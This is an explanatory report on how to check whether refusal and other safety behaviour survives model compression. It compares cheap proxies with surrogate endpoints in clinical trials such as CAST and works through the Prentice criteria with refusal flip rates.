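# Validating cheap proxies for whether alignment survives model compression

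## Compressed models and the wish for a cheap safety check

Model compression makes a trained language model smaller or cheaper to run. A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). Developers usually release these weights at 16 bits each. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) converted a Llama model with 8 billion weights to a widely used 4-bit format, which cut its file size of about 15 gibibytes by 69%. The model's average score over five benchmarks fell from 69.5 to 69.2, and it wrote text 1.8 times as fast on ordinary server processors.

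Because the savings are that large, most chat models on laptops and phones are 4-bit copies. A third party often makes the copy with a single command, and people usually check only its capability, according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* They take it on trust that the copy still refuses what the original refused. In this report, "reference model" means the original, and "checkpoint" means a saved copy made by one method at one setting.

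### How compression works

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. Take a weight of 0.37 and a grid with a step of 0.25. Dividing gives 0.37 / 0.25 = 1.48, and the nearest whole number is 1. The file keeps that 1, and the software turns it back into 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 when the model runs. The weight has lost 0.12, close to the worst case of half a step. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the operation as

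Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where w is a weight, N the number of bits and Δ the step. The largest weight in a group sets the step for the whole group. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 2, the step is 2/8 = 0.25, as in the example. With 8 bits it is 2/128, about 0.016, and 0.37 becomes 0.375. Since one unusually large weight coarsens the grid for all its neighbours, many formats give each small group of weights a step of its own. Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, puts the typical group at 32 to 128 weights.

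Work on compressed models often mentions GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers. Its labels give the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q8_0 is an 8-bit version and Q4_K_M is a medium-sized 4-bit one. Lin and colleagues, who developed AWQ, found that leaving about 1% of the weights unrounded, those that multiply the largest inputs, removes much of the damage from rounding. AWQ protects these weights by scaling them up before rounding and scaling their inputs down by the same factor. For example, a weight of 0.37 doubles to 0.74, rounds to 0.75, and acts as 0.375 once its input is halved. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix column by column and, after each column, adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026) describes and extends this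 procedure. Both AWQ and GPTQ use a sample of text to determine which inputs are typical. Lin and colleagues drew theirs from pretraining data, so their method limits error on ordinary text in particular.

Quantization can also compress the key-value cache instead of the weights. While a model writes, it keeps two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer, and reuses them at each new step. In long conversations, this cache takes up most of the memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) explains that rounding these vectors adds a small error to every attention score, the number that sets how much weight the model gives an earlier token. This compression is a server setting, so the weights file can be identical to the one the developer tested.

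Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero individually or by deleting whole rows, attention heads or layers, usually the ones whose removal changes the model's outputs least. Distillation trains a separate student model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a teacher. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used distillation to make a student with 8 billion weights from R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion. A student can learn the teacher's skills without learning to refuse the requests that the teacher refuses.

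### What safety training adds

Initial training on large amounts of text teaches a model to continue text, harmful or not. Developers then train it on example replies and adjust it toward the replies preferred by people, or by another model applying written principles. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting changes to the weights as relatively small but targeted. The aim is a model that refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully even when a falsehood is widely believed, does not rely on stereotypes, and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the training. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested compressed models on all four behaviours. Any of them can serve as the safety outcome, the result that matters after compression, though most of the evidence concerns refusal.

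Refusal is easy to disturb because the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. If a refusal and a compliant opening have nearly the same probability, a small numerical error can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the reply follows from it. The decision also depends heavily on a small number of directions in the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes), so an error along those directions can have a disproportionately large effect.

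The size of the rounding error does not determine how it affects a model's safety. Kaya compared 4-bit rounding with shuffled and random errors of equal size. Quantization made Llama-3.2-3B more cautious: it complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. In a different test, where Kaya forced the opening tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often than the original did. The shuffled and random errors moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Both shifts therefore came from the particular rounding error in each copy. Kaya studied only three models, with 3 to 4 billion weights each. If the finding holds more widely, a clean result for one 4-bit copy is weak evidence that another is safe.

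### A model that became censored again

In 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to discuss topics censored in China. According to its model card, Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and model judges to look for evasive replies. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, then searched the 70-billion-weight version for topics it would refuse. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of topics, none of which the unquantized 16-bit model refused. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer, while the 16-bit model described the protests. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the quantized version, although the tests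 during development had used the unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Nobody has established the cause. One contributor to the online discussion *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* suggested that fine-tuning had moved the weights by less than a rounding step, so rounding undid it. The arithmetic only partly supports this. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.37 to 0.33, both values round to 0.25 on a grid with a step of 0.25, and the change is lost. If it moves the weight from 0.37 to 0.38, the rounded value jumps from 0.25 to 0.50. Over millions of weights, rounding erases most small changes and magnifies a few, so it probably distorted the fine-tuning rather than cleanly erasing it.

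The failure was also unusual because quantization brought back refusals that the company Perplexity had trained the model to drop. This suggests that quantization puts the most recently trained behaviour at risk, which in most chat models includes refusing harmful requests.

### Measuring the safety outcome

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests. The refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 37.3% to 30.7% when the model was quantized to 4 bits.

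*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful reply. A reply may neither refuse nor contain anything harmful, so this rate is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate. It also depends heavily on the attack. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat under ordinary conditions. With sampling settings altered to weaken refusals, the uncompressed model reached 29.8% and its 4-bit AWQ copy 42.4%. Compression accounts for the 12.6 points between the last two figures. Comparing 42.4% with 0.3% would wrongly attribute the attack's effect to compression as well.

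Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, for instance because a question about killing a computer process contains the word "kill". It has to be reported with the refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or strengthen the tendency to refuse. Sometimes it does both at once. When Xu and colleagues cut the cache of Yi-9B to 2 bits, the model refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, but answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

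That last figure is a refusal flip rate. The other measures describe one model at a time; the flip rate compares two models request by request:

refusal flip rate = (harmful requests that the reference model refuses and the compressed model answers) / (harmful requests that the reference model refuses)

Suppose the reference model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the compressed model answers 12 of those 80. The flip rate is 12/80 = 15%. If the compressed model also refuses 6 of the 20 requests that the reference model answered, its refusal rate is 74%, 6 points below the reference model's. If it refused 12 of those 20 instead, its refusal rate would be 80%, the same as the reference model's, but the flip rate would still be 15%. Xu and colleagues call this measure ConditionalFlip. For a Qwen model on standard serving software, they found a rate of 30.3% with one 8-bit cache format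 and 7.1% with another.

Some judged labels flip even when compression barely changes the model. Kaya's 8-bit copies predicted text practically as well as the originals, but the label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rate did not clearly shift. The replies had a forced compliant opening, and many were borderline between refusing and complying, so labels may flip less often in other settings. Even so, a flip rate of a few percent is hard to interpret without the rate for a nearly lossless copy on the same prompts.

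### The approval decision

A developer may have a full set of safety results for one reference model and many compressed checkpoints made from it. Kurt produced 13 from a single model without changing the cache. Differences in serving software add to the number, since Kaya found that two 4-bit formats from different programs affected the same model differently at the same number of bits per weight. For each checkpoint, the developer must decide whether the reference model's results are enough to justify releasing it or whether it needs the full tests again.

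Those tests cost money at every stage. Xu and colleagues' battery has 1,894 prompts, of which 541 test instruction-following and most of the rest test safety. Running it on 13 checkpoints yields 24,622 replies. A judge model must then read each one, and a careful developer will also want to check the judge, as Kadadekar did by having another model relabel 11,470 replies. Human labour is hard to avoid too, because a judge model can miss harmful replies. In one of Kaya's tests, the judge found harm in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while the human labels implied a rate of 38.3%. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand for that study. At a minute each, that would take more than 13 hours, and doing the same for each of 13 checkpoints would take one person over four working weeks. Kadadekar's battery also leaves out attacks spread over several turns of conversation, languages other than English, and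 leaks of private data, so testing for those would add to the work.

A proxy is appealing because it is a cheaper measurement that could stand in for the safety outcome, much as doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint for strokes. Many developers already use one informally. Kadadekar describes a common order of work in which quality checks come first and safety tests later, if at all. Relying on a proxy can lead developers to test a sound checkpoint needlessly, which wastes some money, or to approve a checkpoint that has lost its refusals, which puts an unsafe model in front of users. The second error is much worse, so a proxy that tracks safety well on average may still be unfit for approving any checkpoint. Kadadekar therefore requires that the correlation also hold across model families and quantization methods.

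The candidate proxies fall into four families. Quality scores measure how well the compressed model still does ordinary tasks, using perplexity (how badly it predicts ordinary text), benchmark accuracy or the similarity of its replies to reference answers. Distance measures, chiefly KL divergence, show how far its next-token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. Internal measurements track changes in the weights or activations that seem to underlie safety behaviour, such as the direction that largely controls refusal. Short refusal tests give the compressed model a small set of harmful requests and count the refusals, or check whether their wording has changed.

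## Surrogate endpoints and the failure of the antiarrhythmic drugs

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as one that a trial uses in place of a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers expect it to predict the benefit or harm that matters. In cancer trials, for example, tumour response stands in for survival. Depending on the disease and the definition, between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome. A trial that measures blood pressure can use fewer patients and shorter follow-up than one that waits for deaths, but small, short trials reveal little about a treatment's harms.

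### Correlates, risk markers and surrogates

Tobacco-stained fingers are more common among people who develop lung cancer, because smoking causes both. The stains are a correlate of cancer and also a risk marker, since a doctor can use them to predict that a patient is more likely than most to develop it. But scrubbing the fingers does not prevent cancer, so the stains cannot serve as a surrogate for judging a treatment.

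A treatment's effect on a surrogate has to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome. The biostatistician DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, adds that a surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effects on the outcome. Prentice had already formalized a similar requirement in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989).

The same distinction applies to compressed models. Models that predict text well may also tend to refuse more reliably, which would make perplexity a correlate of safety. A reference model that refuses most harmful requests by a narrow margin may be more likely to lose refusals when compressed, which would make the margin a risk marker. But a developer can't determine from either fact whether a particular checkpoint has lost its refusals. That requires a proxy whose change from the reference model to the checkpoint tracks the change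 in refusals.

### Why suppressing extra heartbeats seemed safe

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, often without noticing them. Maloney (1989) recounts in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that several studies had found higher death rates among patients with more of these beats, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. A causal link was also plausible, because an extra beat might set off a very fast or chaotic rhythm in the same chambers, which is often how sudden cardiac death happens. A portable recorder can count the beats in a day, whereas counting deaths takes a large trial.

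The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats well. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also prescribed them widely for benign extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. Earlier trials of suppression were too small to be conclusive, according to Wiki Journal Club, and a pilot study with about 500 patients had tested only whether a larger trial was feasible.

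### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the larger trial, CAST. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients, according to the registry entry copied in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists the entry rules. Patients had to have survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and have at least six extra beats an hour. If the attack was more than 90 days old, their heart also had to be weakened, expelling less than 40% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The trial excluded people whose arrhythmia made them faint or nearly faint, and those with long runs of rapid beats.

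Before randomization, doctors tried the drugs openly on each patient and used recordings to check whether the extra beats subsided. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counts 2,309 patients recruited by 30 March 1989. One of three drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients were randomized. The investigators assigned 1,455 to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo, and the other 272 to the third drug, moricizine, or placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. This was a favorable test of the surrogate, because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats of every patient in the drug groups.

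In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. That is 7.7% against 3.0%, a relative risk of 2.5 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final totals, which NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives, were slightly higher. They break down by cause as follows:

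| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Over an average of ten months, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal episodes of rapid heart rhythm were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, so a trial that tracked those events instead of deaths would also have missed the danger.

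Most of the excess in other cardiac deaths came from new heart attacks with shock, which killed 11 patients on the drugs and 3 on placebo. Maloney had suggested that such drugs might make a fatal rhythm more likely when the heart muscle is short of blood, but the investigators could not establish the mechanism. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of how the investigators chose the drugs, reports that they also ended a follow-up trial of moricizine early, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

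### The inference that failed

Doctors had reasoned that since patients with many extra heartbeats die more often, and the drugs remove extra beats, the drugs should prevent deaths. Both premises were true, but the conclusion was false. The first premise is about differences between patients, while the conclusion is about how the same patients would do with and without a drug. Extra beats may partly be a sign of damaged heart muscle, in which case a drug can suppress them without repairing the damage.

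A simple additive model shows what was missing:

effect of the drug on deaths = a × b + c

Here a is the drug's effect on the number of extra beats, b is the change in the risk of death that each extra beat causes, and c is the drug's effect on the risk of death by all other routes. The open trial of the drugs on each patient had shown that a was negative. The earlier studies had measured the correlation between extra beats and deaths, which is not the same as b. Nobody had measured c. In the final figures, the total effect was an increase of 4.8 percentage points in the risk of death. If extra beats do no harm, b is zero and all 4.8 points come from c. If they do some harm, suppressing them prevented some deaths, and c must have been larger than 4.8 points.

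Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who did not would have concealed the problem. A later analysis of both trials found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death than those whose beats were hard to suppress, and a 34% lower risk after adjusting for other differences. Responders were at lower risk to begin with, so a doctor who saw them outlive non-responders could easily have credited the drug by mistake. Only comparison with the placebo group showed that the drug was killing some patients. A developer could make the same mistake after noticing that checkpoints with good quality scores tend to keep their refusals. Those models may simply be more robust to compression in both respects, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence of what a new compression method will do to them.

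### How a surrogate misleads

In 1996 Thomas Fleming and DeMets diagrammed the causal structures behind such failures. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces the diagram.

In the simplest case, something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate, like the stained fingers, is not on the causal path to the outcome. There is then no reason to expect a treatment that changes the surrogate to change the outcome. In compression, coarse rounding can both worsen perplexity and weaken refusals, but a method that restores perplexity may restore none of the refusals.

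A surrogate can also lie on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. If extra beats triggered a third of sudden deaths, a harmless drug that abolished them would prevent at most a third of those deaths, even though heart recordings would show no extra beats. Likewise, a repair that restores a compressed model's refusal direction may leave the model unable to recognise a disguised request as harmful.

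CAST best fits the case in which a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets describe two ways this can happen. The surrogate can be insensitive to how the treatment works, or the treatment can have other effects unrelated to the disease. In compression, the danger is that rounding error damages refusal but spares general text prediction. Kadadekar found that compressing a Llama model of about a billion weights with GPTQ raised its score for similarity to reference answers by 8.5 points while lowering its refusal rate by 68 points.

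Kadadekar also looked for how this could happen. The neurons that reacted most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This makes a bypass plausible, but the imbalance was not specific to the checkpoints that had lost their refusals while keeping their quality, so it cannot explain why only some checkpoints fail.

### Two kinds of cholesterol

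People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and the drug torcetrapib raises HDL. A trial gave torcetrapib or placebo to about 15,000 people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes, all of whom also took a statin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug. After a year, mean HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. But the torcetrapib group's rate of cardiovascular events was 25% higher than the placebo group's, and its rate of death from any cause was 58% higher.

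The investigators expected the drug's effect on blood pressure to explain part of this. However, the patients whose blood pressure rose most had lower mortality than the rest, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Other possible causes were a rise in the hormone aldosterone and the drug's intended action on HDL. Nobody could settle the cause even with the full trial results, so expecting researchers to list every bypass in advance would be optimistic.

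LDL cholesterol has been a much more reliable surrogate. Statins lower it and prevent heart attacks, but Newswise's *Study compares CV risk reduction of statin vs nonstatin therapies* explains that it was uncertain whether other ways of lowering it work as well. Marc Sabatine and colleagues pooled 49 trials with 312,175 participants to find out. 2 Minute Medicine's *Reducing LDL-C reduces subsequent cardiovascular risk* reports that, for each reduction of 1 millimole per litre, the relative risk of a major vascular event was 0.77 with statins and 0.75 with other treatments that, like statins, work mainly by increasing the number of receptors that clear LDL from the blood. If each further millimole reduces risk by the same proportion, a new drug of this kind that lowers LDL by 2 millimoles per litre should cut the risk to about 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59 of what it was.

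That prediction is credible because dozens of trials measured both quantities and the new drug would share a mechanism with the old ones. Such predictions can fail badly without a shared mechanism. Hormone replacement therapy improves cholesterol levels after menopause, but a randomized trial found that it increased cardiac events. The evidence also covers only vascular events. DeMets warns that a surrogate may track one clinical endpoint and miss others. Similarly, a proxy that tracks refusal may provide no information about bias or truthfulness.

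A compression class, the set of models, methods and settings for which someone has validated a proxy, is the counterpart of a family of drugs. Evidence that a proxy works for 4-bit GPTQ copies of small models would not automatically extend to a quantized key-value cache.

### How far the analogy holds

In some respects compression is much easier to study than medicine. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes an approach in which every trial participant has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, and researchers can observe only one of them. CAST showed that the drugs killed people, but nobody could tell which of the 63 patients who died on them would have lived on placebo. Developers can test the same model with and without compression, so they observe both outcomes for every prompt when they compute a refusal flip rate. They can repeat the test, try every bit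 width from eight down to two, and have results within hours. Because the safety outcome is expensive but quick to measure, they can also collect it alongside the proxy for many checkpoints, which gives them the evidence needed to validate the proxy.

The weak point is the number of independent cases. In CAST, one patient's death was almost independent of the next patient's. Seven copies of one model at different bit widths share the same original weights and safety training, so testing them is more like examining one patient seven times. Kadadekar's 45 compressed checkpoints come from six models in four families, an average of 7.5 per model. A standard correction for clustered data divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases within a cluster. If ρ were 0.5, the 45 checkpoints would carry about as much information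 as 45 / (1 + 6.5 × 0.5), or 11, independent ones. If ρ were 0.8, they would carry about as much as 7.

Compression is also a less uniform treatment than flecainide, since "4-bit" alone covers several formats. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, the statistician Schultzberg (2026) applies surrogate theory to changes in products built on language models. His method requires past changes and the next one to come from the same population, which he calls the paper's strongest assumption. New compression methods appear often enough to make that assumption harder to justify.

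Deaths are also easier to count than unsafe replies. A benchmark refusal rate is a stand-in for harm in real use, and it usually depends on a judge model. Schultzberg shows that a judge that is equally accurate on both versions only rescales the difference between them, but unequal accuracy can reverse its sign. Suppose 20% of the reference model's replies and 25% of the compressed model's are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of the harmful replies from each, with no false alarms, flags 18% and 22.5% of replies. If the compressed model wraps more of its harmful replies in disclaimers and the judge catches only 60% of them, it flags 15% of that model's replies, and compression appears to have made the model safer. A proxy validated against those labels would reproduce the error.

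Doctors used the suppression of extra beats as evidence that a drug did good, whereas a developer who compresses a model wants evidence only that it has not become more dangerous. An unchanged proxy must therefore mean an unchanged safety outcome, so the proxy has to respond to every way compression could do serious damage. Surrogates are weakest on this point, since CAST's recordings showed the benefit the doctors were looking for but not the harm.

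## Testing a proxy within one experiment with the Prentice criteria

CAST's drugs probably killed patients by a route that the heart recordings did not show. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to check whether a treatment could affect the true outcome by a route that the surrogate misses. The check needs only one experiment, as long as the researchers measured both the surrogate and the true outcome.

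### The definition and the four criteria

Let Z stand for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice calls S a surrogate for T if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. In symbols:

P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

Here P(S | Z) is the distribution of S within a treatment group, and P(S) is its distribution over all groups. The left side means that the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged. The definition applies only to the treatments being compared. For example, blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol.

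In a compression experiment, the unit of study is a harmful prompt instead of a patient, and the reference model (Z = 0) and the compressed model (Z = 1) both answer every prompt. Let S be whether the reply opens with a refusal, and T whether the full reply gives harmful help. S takes less work to measure, because a program can read it from the first few words, while T requires the complete reply and a judge.

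Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out Prentice's approach as four criteria:

| Criterion | In symbols | For a compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the outcome | P(T given Z) ≠ P(T) | Compression changes how often replies give harmful help |
| Effect on the proxy | P(S given Z) ≠ P(S) | Compression changes how often replies open with a refusal |
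| Prediction | P(T given S) ≠ P(T) | Harmful help is more common after some openings than others |
| Independence | P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S) | After the same kind of opening, both models are equally likely to give harmful help |

In CAST, extra heartbeats met all but the independence criterion. To see what independence adds, split the outcome by the value of the proxy:

P(T | Z) = sum over s of P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

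The treatment, Z, appears twice on the right side of the equation because it can change both how often each value of the proxy occurs and the risk that goes with a given value. Independence removes Z from the risk, so the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing the proxy. If the proxy's distribution stays the same, the outcome's distribution must too. A developer makes this inference when approving a compressed model because its proxy has not changed. A proxy that meets the independence criterion has unit-level surrogacy.

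### Proxies with no value for a single prompt

Perplexity on a text corpus and bits per weight each give one number for a whole model. In an experiment with one reference model and one compressed model, that number identifies which model wrote a reply, so S carries the same information as Z. The independence criterion then holds trivially, because fixing S leaves no second model to compare. Any label that differs between the two models, such as the file name, would also meet this criterion. The criteria therefore cannot show whether these proxies work, and any evidence for the proxies has to come from many compressed models.

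A developer can compute KL divergence for each prompt, but the reference model's divergence from itself is always zero, so the two models almost never share a value at which to compare them. The criteria do suit the probability that the first token begins a refusal, a reading along the refusal direction, and refusal openings, since these vary from prompt to prompt in both models.

### A worked example

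The numbers in this example are invented. The reference model opens with a refusal on 90% of harmful prompts, and the compressed model on 80%. Both go on to give harmful help after 2% of refusal openings and 80% of other openings. The share of replies that give harmful help is then:

- Reference model: 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 80% = 9.8%
- Compressed model: 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 80% = 17.6%

The independence criterion holds because both models have the same risk of harm when a response opens with a refusal (2%) and when it doesn't (80%). The entire 7.8-point rise comes from the 10% of prompts that lost their opening refusal, which raised their risk of harm by 78 points.

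Now suppose the compressed model more often apologises and then helps anyway, so harmful help follows 10% of its refusal openings. Its harm rate becomes 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 80% = 24.0%, a rise of 14.2 points. The change in openings still accounts for 7.8 points, so the proxy explains 7.8 / 14.2, or about 55%, of the rise. The other 6.4 points come from the increase in harmful help after refusal openings, which the proxy does not measure.

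A compressed model could also still open 90% of its responses with a refusal, but then help anyway in 10% of those. Its harm rate would be 17.0%, compared with 9.8% for the reference model, even though the proxy would be unchanged.

Whether independence holds can depend on what counts as a refusal opening. Prentice faced the same problem with "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition had to be broad enough that women without advanced cancer had little risk of dying from the disease, but strict enough that women with it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. If a developer counts every opening disclaimer as a refusal, the refusals will include replies that go on to help, and compression may make those more common. If only a flat "no" counts, the non-refusals will include many safe replies, and compression may change their share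 of that group.

### Failing to find a bypass

Researchers test for independence by checking whether the treatment still has an effect after they adjust for the surrogate. A clear remaining effect disqualifies the surrogate. But Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) point out in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* that finding no significant effect does not prove that there is none.

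Buyse and Molenberghs give an example in which such a result is weak evidence. In a trial of the drug interferon-α for an eye disease, they asked whether losing two lines of vision on an eye chart by six months could serve as a surrogate for losing three by one year. The drug roughly doubled the odds of both. After adjustment for vision at six months, its effect on vision at one year was no longer significant, so the surrogate passed. But the trial had only 190 patients, and its estimate of the share of the effect that the surrogate explained was too imprecise to distinguish a useless surrogate from a perfect one (45%, with a 95% confidence interval from −30% to 435%).

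Compression experiments face the same problem. Suppose that, among replies that open with a refusal, compression raises the rate of harmful help from 2% to 4%. A test with 300 prompts that treats the two models' replies as independent has only about a one in four chance of detecting the rise. The remedy is to decide in advance how large a remaining effect would be tolerable, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. With 3,000 prompts and no true difference, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.8 percentage points either side of zero. Few drug trials could enroll ten times as many patients to validate a surrogate, but a developer can add prompts by paying only to generate and judge the replies.

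The statistical model can also falsely show that a treatment has an effect that bypasses the proxy. Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019), in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, simulated vaccines that worked entirely through a measured immune response. When the vaccine was highly effective, a standard logistic model wrongly showed a remaining effect in 34% of runs, because it assumed the wrong shape for the link between immune response and infection. Adding a squared term cut this to 4%. The same error can occur with a continuous proxy, such as a score along the refusal direction, but not with a yes/no proxy, such as whether a response opens with a refusal.

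### The proportion explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the effect a surrogate explains, instead of only testing whether it explains everything:

proportion explained = 1 − (treatment effect adjusted for the surrogate / unadjusted treatment effect)

A researcher could accept a surrogate if the confidence interval for the proportion of the treatment effect it explains lay entirely above, say, 50% or 75%. In a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men, adjusting for cholesterol after one year halved the drug's effect on heart disease, so cholesterol explained 50% of the effect, but the confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%. The measure is unstable because it divides by the treatment effect, which is often small and uncertain. It also isn't a true proportion, because it exceeds 100% whenever adjustment reverses the direction of the effect.

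Freedman and colleagues concluded that the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its standard error. Even then, in the most favourable case they calculated, if a surrogate truly explained the whole effect, a study would have a 92% chance of showing that it explained more than half and only a 25% chance of showing that it explained more than three quarters.

In the worked example, a rise in harm from 9.8% to 24.0% reaches four standard errors with about 215 prompts, but a rise from 9.8% to 11.8% would need about 7,700 prompts. The measure therefore works less well on the mildly damaged checkpoints that a developer might want to approve than on badly damaged ones. If compression does not increase harm, the proportion is undefined because there is no effect to explain.

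The proportion explained also depends on the scale used to measure effects. The 55% in the worked example came from differences in percentage points. Freedman and colleagues measured effects in log odds, and on that scale their formula gives about 5% for the same data. The gap is so large because compression multiplied the odds of harm by 5.4 after refusal openings and left them unchanged after other openings, while the formula assumes one common effect. Their procedure checks that assumption first, and with enough prompts it would reject the proxy at that stage. A developer who reports a proportion explained should also report the scale and the harm rate after each kind of opening.

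Buyse and Molenberghs preferred two other quantities: the association between surrogate and outcome within each treatment group, and the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. A researcher could use the relative effect to predict the outcome in a later trial. In the eye trial it was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15. A single experiment cannot show whether this ratio would stay the same under another treatment, and a proxy that predicts the outcome well within experiments can still predict it badly across them.

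### Comparing replies with the same opening

Randomization makes treatment groups comparable at the start of a trial, but patients with the same surrogate value may still differ between groups afterwards, because other causes may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Similarly, both models answer the same set of prompts, but the prompts on which the compressed model still opens with a refusal may be easier than those on which the reference model does.

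Suppose a test has 200 blatant and 200 disguised harmful requests. The reference model opens with a refusal on all 400 but then helps with 12, all of them disguised, so its rate of harmful help after a refusal opening is 12/400, or 3%. The compressed model opens with a refusal on all 200 blatant requests but only 100 disguised ones, and then helps with 9, again all disguised. Its rate is 9/300, also 3%, so the independence criterion appears to hold. But among disguised requests alone, the rate rises from 6% (12/200) to 9% (9/100).

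Comparing the models separately for each type of request would reveal this, if the developer knows which types matter. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the point that adjusting for a surrogate is not the same as controlling it by experiment. Doctors usually cannot set a patient's surrogate to a chosen value, but developers can come much closer by writing the same refusal opening into both models' replies and letting each model continue. Any difference in harm then cannot come from the opening. However, a model may treat words written for it differently from a refusal it produced itself, which weakens the test.

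Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B with forced compliant openings was an experiment of this kind, and the 4-bit copy still did worse than the original. So in at least one model, quantization affected harm in a way that checking the opening would not detect.

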